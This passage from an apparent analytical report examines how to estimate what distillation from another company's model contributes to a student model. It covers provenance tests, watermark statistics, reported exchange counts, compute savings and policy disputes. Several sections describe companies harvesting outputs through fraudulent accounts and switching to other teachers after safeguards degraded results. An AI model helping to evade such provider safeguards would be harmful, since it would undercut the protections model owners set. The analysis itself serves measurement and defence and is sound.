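A low linear datamodeling score may therefore reflect noisy training, and scores from studies with different numbers of seeds are not directly comparable. Using few subsets also biases the score, usually towards zero. Vary and colleagues show how to correct both problems. Using as few as two runs per subset, they could estimate the standard five-run score just as accurately with between a half and a fifth of the retrainings.

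### A check-list for a reported attribution figure

These checks apply to any claim that a teacher's data accounts for a certain amount of a student's capability. A failed check shows that the figure is weak evidence of the contribution's size, not that the contribution was zero.

| What to check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| The alternative | The analyst does not specify whether the teacher data is removed or replaced, or measures the effect of rewriting it instead. |
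| The test | The only evidence of accuracy is retrieval or a linear datamodeling score, with no removal of whole groups. |
| The size of the effect | The analyst reports rank correlations but never compares predicted and actual changes in the same unit. |
| The size of the group | Predictions fall further short of retraining as the removed group grows, as in the 100-number example. |
| Overlap | Two sources each seem to matter little, but removing both causes a large loss. |
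| A random control | Removing the highest-scoring examples has no more effect than removing as many random ones. |
| Text the student never saw | The method gives similar scores to the teacher's training examples and to new text from the same teacher. |
| The training procedure | The formula assumes plain gradient descent although the developer used AdamW, or leaves out a later training stage. |
| Thoroughly learned text | The teacher's total rises sharply when the analyst switches from the ordinary loss to log-odds. |
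| Random variation | The effect changes sign between seeds, or the analyst ran only one seed. |
| The choice of method | Another reasonable method or setting gives a very different total, or the analyst chose the method after seeing the results. |
| The size of the student | The analyst tested the method only on much smaller models, and its error grows from one size to the next. |

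## Estimating the contribution without the developer's training data

Outsiders rarely have the training set needed for an ablation or an attribution method. A company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model has the competing model's outputs, sometimes that model's published weights, and the company's own records of customer requests. This evidence can show with some confidence whether the student was trained on the teacher's outputs, but it reveals less about how much of that text the developer used and very little about how much it improved the student.

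### Testing whether the developer used the teacher

A provenance test looks for features that a student would be unlikely to have unless it had trained on a particular teacher's outputs. The simplest tests use style. Epoch AI describes "slop forensics", which identifies the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often and arranges the models in something like an evolutionary tree. An analyst can also train a classifier to recognise which of several models wrote a text, then run it on the student's answers.

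One such tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a source of training text. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have been trained on data from DeepSeek's. A shared style does not show which of two models learned from the other, or whether both picked it up from a third model or the web.

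Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert explains this as a by-product of next-token training, in which a student learns clusters of tokens that recur in the teacher's text. But a model could also pick up the name from chatbot transcripts on the web, and a developer can remove the name from the training data with a simple search.

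Shared mistakes are harder to attribute to coincidence than shared correct answers, because there are usually many ways to get a question wrong and few ways to get it right. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained small classifiers to recognise which sprays of particles in a collider came from top quarks. They distilled six teachers into five students and found that the students copied even mistakes that only their own teacher made. Those students learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the copying may be weaker in a language model trained only on another model's text.

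To apply the idea to a language model, an analyst could collect 200 varied questions on which the suspected teacher gives a wrong answer that other models rarely give. If unrelated models repeat those errors 5 percent of the time, a student with no connection to the teacher would repeat about 10 of them, with a standard deviation of about 3. A student that repeats 24 is 4.5 standard deviations above that. The result depends heavily on the 5 percent rate, which has to come from models that were not trained on the teacher's text. Such models are scarce now that so much chatbot text is on the web.

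If the teacher's owner watermarks its text, it can look for traces of the watermark in the student. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens select half of the vocabulary at each position, and the teacher slightly favours tokens from that half. About 50 percent of the tokens in ordinary text are favoured ones. A student that trained on enough watermarked text may acquire a weak version of the same preference. If a sample of n tokens contains G favoured ones, the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds chance is

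z = (G − n/2) / (½√n).

If 52 percent of tokens are favoured, z is about 1.3 in a sample of 1,000 tokens and 4 in a sample of 10,000. A z of 4 or more would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests, provided the analyst counts each repeated phrase only once. The test requires the key, and it cannot detect text that the teacher generated before its owner introduced the watermark.

The owner's records allow a more exact statistical test when the student's weights are public. For each prompt a suspected account sent, the owner has the answer the teacher returned. The owner can generate nine more answers with the same version of the teacher, keep them private, and check which of the ten the student assigns the highest probability per token. If the student never trained on the returned answers, they will come first about a tenth of the time. Over 1,000 prompts that is 100 times, with a standard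 deviation of about 9.5, so 150 would be very strong evidence that the student trained on them. Style cannot explain such a result, because the same teacher wrote all ten answers. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since the developer may have rewritten the answers, or later training may have weakened their effect on the student.

#### Error rates

Each of these tests can flag a student that didn't use the teacher or miss one that did, and even a low false positive rate can make many of the flags wrong. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of the students that used a teacher and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If a quarter of the tested models used the teacher, about 14 percent of the flags are wrong. If only 5 percent used it, about half are wrong. Testing a student against ten possible teachers, none of which it used, gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false match at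 the same false positive rate if the errors are independent.

Neither Epoch AI nor Agarwal and colleagues give a false-positive rate for large language models. Estimating one reliably would require many such models with known training histories, which developers seldom disclose. Calculated odds such as one in 30,000 account only for chance within the sample, not for the possibility that the student learned from the teacher's text on the web, as DeepSeek says may have happened with OpenAI's.

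Even when a provenance test establishes with certainty that one model was trained on another's outputs, it doesn't measure how much those outputs contributed. Agarwal and colleagues used the same distillation settings for every pairing, and every student improved on their main measures. But the average improvement in rejecting false signals ranged from 9 percent with the weakest teacher to 40 percent with the strongest. In the experiments by Kajitsuka and colleagues, most students got worse at mathematics after distillation, though a good provenance test would still have flagged them.

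### Estimating how much text the developer collected

The best-known counts come from the teacher model's developer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 150,000 exchanges (a request and its response) with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek sought reasoning, grading against lists of criteria, and inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Moonshot's requests covered coding, data analysis, vision and the use of computers and other tools, and MiniMax's focused on tool use and multi-step coding tasks.

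Lambert converted the exchange counts into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax had 16.4 million exchanges between them, which comes to 164 to 410 billion tokens, close to the 150 to 400 billion he gives. Epoch AI gets 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone, using 10,000 tokens per exchange and rounding to 10 million exchanges. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He thinks a dataset ten times that size would be reasonable, so the amount collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

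Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger counts in September. The table applies Lambert's assumption to both sets.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
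| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 4 billion | 10 billion |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion | 575 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121 billion | 303 billion |

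In the row for Alibaba, the conversion implies 75 to 190 times as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset, and Alibaba probably did not fine-tune a model on all of it. Much of the text may be repetition, because when a model works through a long task, each new request usually includes everything that came before. If a session has 20 exchanges and each adds 1,000 tokens, the session has 20,000 tokens of distinct text, but the total across all 20 exchanges is 210,000, more than ten times as much.

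Many exchanges also produced no example for the student to imitate. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Other companies used Claude to score answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these for training.

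The counts omit other text. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors, so requests traced to SenseTime would not include them. Anthropic also can't count what these companies collected from other American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. Outsiders cannot check its records, though it says industry partners observed some of the same activity.

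A token count is a poor guide to how much a model gains. Lambert judged in Interconnects that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. By his assumption, they would contain up to 3.75 billion tokens, and about 4 billion were enough to distill R1 into smaller models. He may still be right, since some of the exchanges were for grading. But his judgement does not cover July, when DeepSeek had about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks.

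### Converting the gain into computing power

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can save several-fold in computing power, as part of an analysis of whether developers with less computing power can catch up. Many Chinese and open-model developers have roughly a tenth of the computing power of the leading American companies. Epoch AI considers whether they could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other companies' methods or training on other companies' outputs (distillation). Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller companies more than the larger ones. Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising because another company has already paid for a good teacher model.

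If an ordinary model needs 5 × 10²⁴ operations of pretraining to reach a score that a distilled student reaches after 10²⁴, distillation appears to have reduced the pretraining compute fivefold. Epoch AI calculated reductions this way for the Qwen2.5 models distilled from R1, but distrusted the results because they varied so much between benchmarks.

Another reason to distrust these estimates is that a distilled student learns to write out long reasoning, which raises mathematics scores whoever the teacher is. When DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, distillation led by only 2.7 points on MATH-500. Much of the large apparent saving on mathematics may therefore come from training the student to reason, which the developer could have done without this teacher. Epoch AI also describes these students as having learned from R1's full probabilities,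 but DeepSeek fine-tuned them on generated text, which makes the example more relevant to disputes over paid interfaces.

Epoch AI's broader evidence has similar problems. Epoch AI treats Olmo 3's sixfold reduction in tokens as only an upper limit on distillation's contribution, and it infers the size of OpenAI's "mini" models from how fast they run. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, which suggests that the smaller model kept most of what users notice, although it does much worse on some benchmarks. OpenAI also had full access to its own teacher model, which a competitor does not have.

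Epoch AI adds four caveats:

- Small students lose a lot. R1's students scored 72.6 percent on the AIME with 32 billion parameters and 28.9 percent with 1.5 billion.
- Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and less well in general, especially where a task needs a lot of factual knowledge.
- The leading companies could keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.
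- Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which a developer has to carry out itself.

Its conclusion is a weak guess that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of three and the leading companies gained nothing similar, a developer with a tenth of their computing power would perform as if it had about a third.

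Even that may be too generous, because it treats a saving in one training run as a saving in the developer's total computing power. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If final runs use a quarter of a company's computing power and distillation reduces that quarter by a factor of three, the total falls by a factor of only 1.2, from 100 units to 83. Distillation could also reduce the computing power used on experiments, if good teacher data spares a developer some failed attempts, but none of the evidence measures that.

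### The dispute over how much it matters

Anthropic makes the strongest public claim for distillation's importance. In February it wrote that the accused companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. In September it reported that, in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. It also found that a student distilled from a leading model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects.

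These experiments could be the best evidence available, since Anthropic can train student models with and without Claude's outputs. But Anthropic reports no scores, numbers of exchanges or control arms. A student model could show "significant uplift" over an untuned base model but almost none over the same base model trained on its own correct answers.

The companies' behaviour is indirect evidence that Claude's outputs were useful to them. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's requests peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These developers evidently thought Claude's outputs were worth having, but the gain need not have been large to justify the cost, because the outputs are cheap compared with expert labour or chips.

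Lambert, the best-known sceptic, doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the post-training of the Chinese models. He does write in Interconnects that a developer without its own training process for some capability can get a massive boost by distilling from the leading model. He also describes distillation as a way to turn money into computing power when chips are hard to get.

Lambert's main reason is the growth of reinforcement learning. Generating the student's own attempts takes most of the computing power in that stage, and another model's text cannot replace them. He says a teacher's answers may still help a lot in new domains, such as the physics benchmark CritPt, on which American models are far ahead. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect as a teacher on Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

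The Zyphra developer who argued that Chinese experts could replace Western data brokers also argues that a teacher's traces are a convenient but unnecessary start for reinforcement learning, and cites R1-Zero as proof. On this view, a developer whose student rarely succeeds can sample many attempts, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on them and repeat, which takes some computing power. A lack of early successes seldom holds a project back. The harder problems are building varied training tasks that a model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably, and a developer has to solve those itself.

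That last step is the weakest, because a teacher model can help with those problems too. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks a model practises on and the programs that check them. It says Zhipu used Claude to write tasks and solutions and to judge outputs, and Xiaomi used it to rebuild software environments from transcripts. If those reports are right, reinforcement learning does not make a student independent of the teacher, and counting the teacher's worked solutions would miss part of its contribution. But the reports do not show that Claude's help was better than an open-weight model could have provided.

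The two sides are partly answering different questions. Given R1-Zero, it is reasonable to think that Chinese progress would continue without American teacher models. It is also reasonable to think that progress would be slower or more expensive, but the evidence above does not give a reliable figure for the delay.

### A model built without another company's teacher

If distillation from other companies' models were indispensable, a model built without it should be far behind those built with it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* offers a test of this, because it describes a reasoning model trained from scratch "without distillation from third-party models". The model has about a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active for any one token.

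| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 87.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 52.8% |

Microsoft AI's announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), says the model matches Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Microsoft and the data company Surge also ran a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, in which professional raters preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

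Microsoft AI tried to exclude all text written by language models from its 30 trillion tokens of pretraining data. It used no open training datasets, avoided sites such as Hugging Face where people share them, and filtered its other sources to remove AI-generated content. According to Microsoft, the model had no exposure to reasoning traces before reinforcement learning began. The process did include self-distillation from Microsoft's own models.

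Other companies' models still had a small role. Microsoft AI used Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to find documents with similar meanings and discard most of the near-duplicates. It also prompted language models to rate the quality of documents, label their topics and extract useful passages. The model extracting passages could only keep or remove text. These uses affected which human text the student was trained on, and Microsoft could measure their effect only by repeating the training with a different filter.

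Some model-written text probably also remained in the pretraining data, which includes web pages from as late as September 2025 and PDFs from as late as December 2025. By then, DeepSeek had long since released R1, and its reasoning traces had begun to spread online. The Zyphra developer doubts that Microsoft removed all of these traces. The model is therefore better evidence of what can be achieved without deliberate distillation than of what can be achieved without any teacher text.

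MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a well-funded developer can reach this level without training on another company's outputs. It also didn't need an enormous pretraining run. Its pretraining and mid-training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. But the figure for MAI-Thinking-1 leaves out reinforcement learning and all the earlier experiments, which may be where a teacher model saves the most compute.

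Comparing delays doesn't isolate the value of distillation, because developers' resources also affect how far behind they are. Claude Opus 4.6 was available in February 2026 and Microsoft's model was in public preview by August, so on one benchmark Microsoft was at most about six months behind. The average gap for Chinese models, some of which had Claude as a teacher, is seven months. The similar gaps don't show that distillation contributed nothing, since Microsoft had 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for pretraining, licensed data and no export controls. A Chinese company with the same methods and fewer chips might have been much further behind without a teacher.

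### Why the gap between countries is a poor measure

The gap between American and Chinese models depends on everything the developers do, including distillation. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every frontier model on its index since 2023. Other comparisons are less clear. In July 2026, Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks it had chosen. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert discusses with Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect, how each side of the argument picks benchmarks that suit it.

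Lambert had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive, but said in July that it seemed to be shrinking. Distillation is one possible reason. Lambert and Brand mention others, including more chips, fewer customers to serve, small teams that concentrate on one model, and the advantage of following an approach someone else has found. Without a comparison in which only distillation changes, nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

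### Using the cut in access as a natural experiment

A sudden loss of access to a teacher could provide such a comparison. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company measured this in reasoning tokens. If Claude's outputs contributed a lot, the students that relied on them should now improve more slowly.

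The simplest test would compare their progress before and after the cut. It would be unreliable, because progress might have slowed or accelerated anyway. A better design also follows developers that did not use Claude and subtracts their change:

estimated effect = (change in progress of affected developers) − (change in progress of unaffected developers).

Suppose the affected developers gained 10 points on a coding test in the six months before the cut and 6 in the six months after it, while the others gained 10 and then 11. The estimated effect is −4 − 1 = −5 points over six months. This calculation assumes that, without the cut, both groups' progress would have changed by the same amount. That assumption could be wrong for several reasons.

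Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers' access to foreign chips increased substantially in the six to nine months before July 2026, despite export restrictions. Domestic chips are also becoming available. A developer that lost access to Claude and gained chips in the same months might show no slowdown.

A model released soon after October trained mostly on data from before the cut. Raschka's 93-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro dates from December 3, less than two months after Anthropic's announcement, so it cannot show how large the gap would be without Claude's outputs. The cut also has no exact date, since Anthropic says it made this progress over the months before the announcement. Lambert points out that Chinese developers used to publish weights within hours or days of finishing training, but very large models need more preparation. That could lengthen the measured gap by perhaps a month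 with no change in capability.

Once models score above 95 percent on a test, it cannot show much further progress, and developers tend to replace old tests with ones that favour their latest model. The analyst needs a fixed set of difficult tests, preferably private, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

The companies can keep using the data they have stored. Alibaba alone had 151 million exchanges in three months, and it can train future models on the best of them. It can also use its own distilled models as teachers, which would pass on some of Claude's contribution without querying Claude again.

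**Other teachers.** Anthropic says Zhipu stopped trying to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills after safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Developers can also use open-weight teachers or buy more data. At the time of a visit in April, the laboratories seemed to use little external data, but in July Lambert and Brand heard about new Chinese companies selling training data and environments.

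The size of the cut is uncertain because Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. If some companies found ways to avoid detection, the measured cut would be larger than the real one.

Cutting the data by 99 percent also does not necessarily remove 99 percent of its contribution. Suppose each tenfold increase in teacher data adds 2 points to a student's score. Cutting the data by 90 percent then lowers the score by 2 points, and cutting it by 99 percent lowers it by 4, regardless of how much the remaining data contributes. A tenth of Alibaba's earlier total would be about 15 million exchanges in three months, close to the number Anthropic reported for all three companies together in February. If significant uplift takes fewer exchanges than these companies collected, as Anthropic maintains, they may still get much of it from the remaining exchanges.

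The number of developers is a further limit. Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Suppose an analyst finds four comparable developers with no sign of having used Claude, and that changes in progress vary between developers with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of the estimated effect is then

6 √(1/7 + 1/4) ≈ 3.8 points,

and the 95 percent interval extends about 8.5 points on either side. An effect of −5 would be indistinguishable from zero. The absence of any sign is also weak evidence that the four developers did not use Claude, and if some of them did, the estimate would shrink towards zero.

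Comparing capabilities within each company would help. The companies mostly asked Claude for coding, tool use and reasoning, so progress in these areas should slow more than in others, such as recall of obscure facts. More chips or a late release would affect both to some extent, but the comparison would remove only part of that influence, because extra computing power for reinforcement learning mainly helps coding and reasoning. If Anthropic is right that gains in reasoning spread to other subjects, the comparison would also understate the effect.

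For such a test to be worthwhile, an analyst would have to choose the benchmarks, the companies and the comparison in advance, then wait for at least one generation of models trained mainly on data from after the cut. The result would estimate how much less capable these companies' models were because the companies had lost most of their access to Claude, after doing their best to replace it. This replacement counterfactual for one teacher could be close to zero even if American models as a group had contributed a great deal.

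## Using the results in policy and legal disputes

Some decisions about distillation require only proof that a developer trained on a teacher's outputs. Others, such as whether to impose costly restrictions on access or how much a defendant should pay, depend on how much the student gained from those outputs. Evidence that is enough for the first kind of decision may be far too weak for the second.

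### Policy decisions that depend on the size of the gain

An AI company can close an account once it has good evidence that the customer broke its terms, even if it doesn't know how much the customer's model gained. The US Commerce Department can also act without knowing the gain. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to that company, if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the use of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts appears to meet this fairly low standard. The article concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

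Forecasting what a restriction will achieve requires an estimate of the contribution under replacement, because developers that lose one teacher can look for another. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the two companies allegedly trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If that is right, losing Claude set them back only by the difference between the two teachers and the effort of switching.

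The choice of counterfactual can determine whether restricting access to teacher models looks more effective than restricting chips. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power, and American teacher models triple the value of each unit, giving it the equivalent of 300. A chip control that halves its computing power leaves it with the equivalent of 150. Cutting off the American models leaves it with 100 if nothing replaces them, so the cutoff looks more effective. But if open-weight teachers and the developer's own models would still double the value of each unit, the cutoff leaves it with the equivalent of 200, and the chip control is more effective.

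An official choosing between the two measures only needs to know whether the remaining teachers multiply the value of computing power by more or less than 1.5, the point at which the measures are equally strong. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving doesn't settle this, because it doesn't separate the American teachers' contribution from what other teachers could have supplied.

The government can also use both measures. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that policy on distillation should address the link between distillation and access to chips. On November 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Because the rule could also slow Chinese progress, it makes the cut in access to Claude harder to use as a natural experiment.

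A penalty meant to deter has to cost the developer more than it expects to gain from using another model's outputs. The expected gain therefore matters more than how much the outputs actually contributed, and the amount the developer spent on access to the other model is a rough minimum for that gain.

### The September 2026 advisory

The strongest official claim about how much developers gain from distillation appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published on September 8. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late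 2024. They infer from the scale and sophistication of these campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development.

This inference is weak. The scale of the campaigns shows that the companies thought the outputs were worth their cost, but not what the companies would have achieved without them. Token counts, even in the billions, are a poor guide to how much a model gains.

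The agencies also imply two different accounts of what would have happened without distillation. If distillation is the core of a company's development, the company should have little without it. But the agencies also write that distillation gives these companies much shorter development times and lower costs, which suggests that they would otherwise have reached the same point later and at greater expense. This second account is more modest and much more plausible, but the agencies don't estimate how much time or money distillation saved.

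#### Whether the teachers came out before the students

The advisory is unusually specific about which teachers each company used, so readers can check whether those teachers existed early enough to be used. The agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Student, with original release | Teachers on the agencies' list | Teachers' release | Could they have taught the original student? |
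|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 (December 2024, January 2025) | GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July to September 2025 | No |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax M2 (October 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Yes |
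| MiniMax M2 | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | No |

Eight of DeepSeek's 12 listed teachers came out after R1. Two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI models, though they may refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The most charitable explanation is that the agencies use "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated both during 2025 and could have used many of the later teachers for those updates. Even then, the dates don't quite fit, because the agencies place this activity between late 2024 and mid-2025, whereas GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

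The dates matter because it was the original R1 that caused alarm in Washington. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That figure covers the final training run of the original V3, so a teacher model released in 2025 cannot have reduced it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have, but the advisory does not indicate by how much.

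The list of what DeepSeek took has nine entries, including legal tasks, creative writing, question answering and the skills of a coach or assistant. It doesn't include mathematics or competitive programming, which R1 became known for. If the list is right, American models may have contributed a good deal to DeepSeek's writing but little to the reasoning that surprised people.

For Moonshot, the agencies do name software engineering and mathematics, and they say the company used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thought Fable 5 came out too late to have affected that model much. Both could be right, since a developer can add a lot of data late in training and gain little from it. Moonshot's list also includes the long-obsolete GPT-3 and GPT-oss-20b, which anyone may download, so it looks more like a record of the models Moonshot queried than of the ones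 that helped it most.

The agencies may have classified evidence that would answer these objections. The published evidence gives good reason to think the companies used American models extensively, but it is weak evidence of how much they gained from them.

### Replies and other official assessments

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress in AI to its own strength and self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called them a deliberate attack on China's development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September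 18 China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Like the accusations, these replies offer little evidence of how much the companies' models gained from distillation. The companies have training records that could show the contribution was small, but they haven't published them.

When American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for Kimi K3 in July, some independent researchers were sceptical, pointing to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two months later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Because OpenAI has access to its own customer logs, its accusation strengthens the case that Moonshot used outputs from OpenAI's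 models. It does little to show whether Kimi K3's capabilities owe more to those outputs or to Moonshot's own innovations.

The White House had made a more limited claim in April. In a memorandum known as NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He also wrote that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). This may be true, but comparing student models with their teachers doesn't measure how much the students gained from distillation. DeepSeek's own small student models fell well short of their teacher but still gained a great deal from its outputs.

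Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models, according to ABC News. That does not follow, because a teacher model's ability does not set a ceiling on its student's. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a small, poorly trained teacher still improved a larger student.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 22, 2026), Helen Toner, the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, said there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies and that it clearly gave them a boost. But she said public information did not show how large the boost was, and she thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they could follow American companies so quickly. She considered several other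 factors at least as important, including the companies' own innovation. She therefore warned Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, which could harm American companies or draw resources away from more serious threats.

Toner's conclusion fits the experimental evidence better than the agencies' does, but her ranking of the factors isn't based on measurement either. In September, after she testified, Anthropic reported much larger exchange counts. These make a large contribution from distillation more plausible, but they don't show that it mattered more than chips or talent. Toner also recommends that the FBI and the intelligence agencies look for private emails, messages and memos about the companies' distillation plans, which could provide better evidence. A developer's internal comparison of two training runs would be far more useful than another count of exchanges.

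By November, some members of Congress had adopted the stronger view. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models. To learn why American companies adopt Chinese models, the committees obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Such documents can show how well the models work for customers, but not how their developers trained them. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted leading American AI developers, so part of the evidence for their finding may not be public.

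### Bills and sanctions

On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which entities had carried out extraction attacks on American models. The government would publish a list of them and consider them for the Entity List, and the president could also block their property. To name a company, the government would need proof that it had extracted the outputs. How much the company's model gained from those outputs would matter in deciding how severely to respond.

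Just Security says the public record does not yet show what role distillation played at each company, and it expects the required assessment to produce findings on this. If officials base those findings on exchange counts alone, they will repeat the advisory's mistake. They would need training records, internal test results or controlled experiments with comparable models.

Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to do so. In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a separate bill directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Developing that guidance would not require an estimate of the gain from distillation, since companies can defend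 their interfaces without one.

As of October 2026, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military.

The government has restricted access further for other reasons. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use certain advanced models, because of their reported offensive capabilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented and notes that it quickly drew a legal challenge. Such a rule also affects ordinary foreign customers, so distillation alone could justify it only if the original model's outputs contributed a lot to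 the distilled model's capabilities.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

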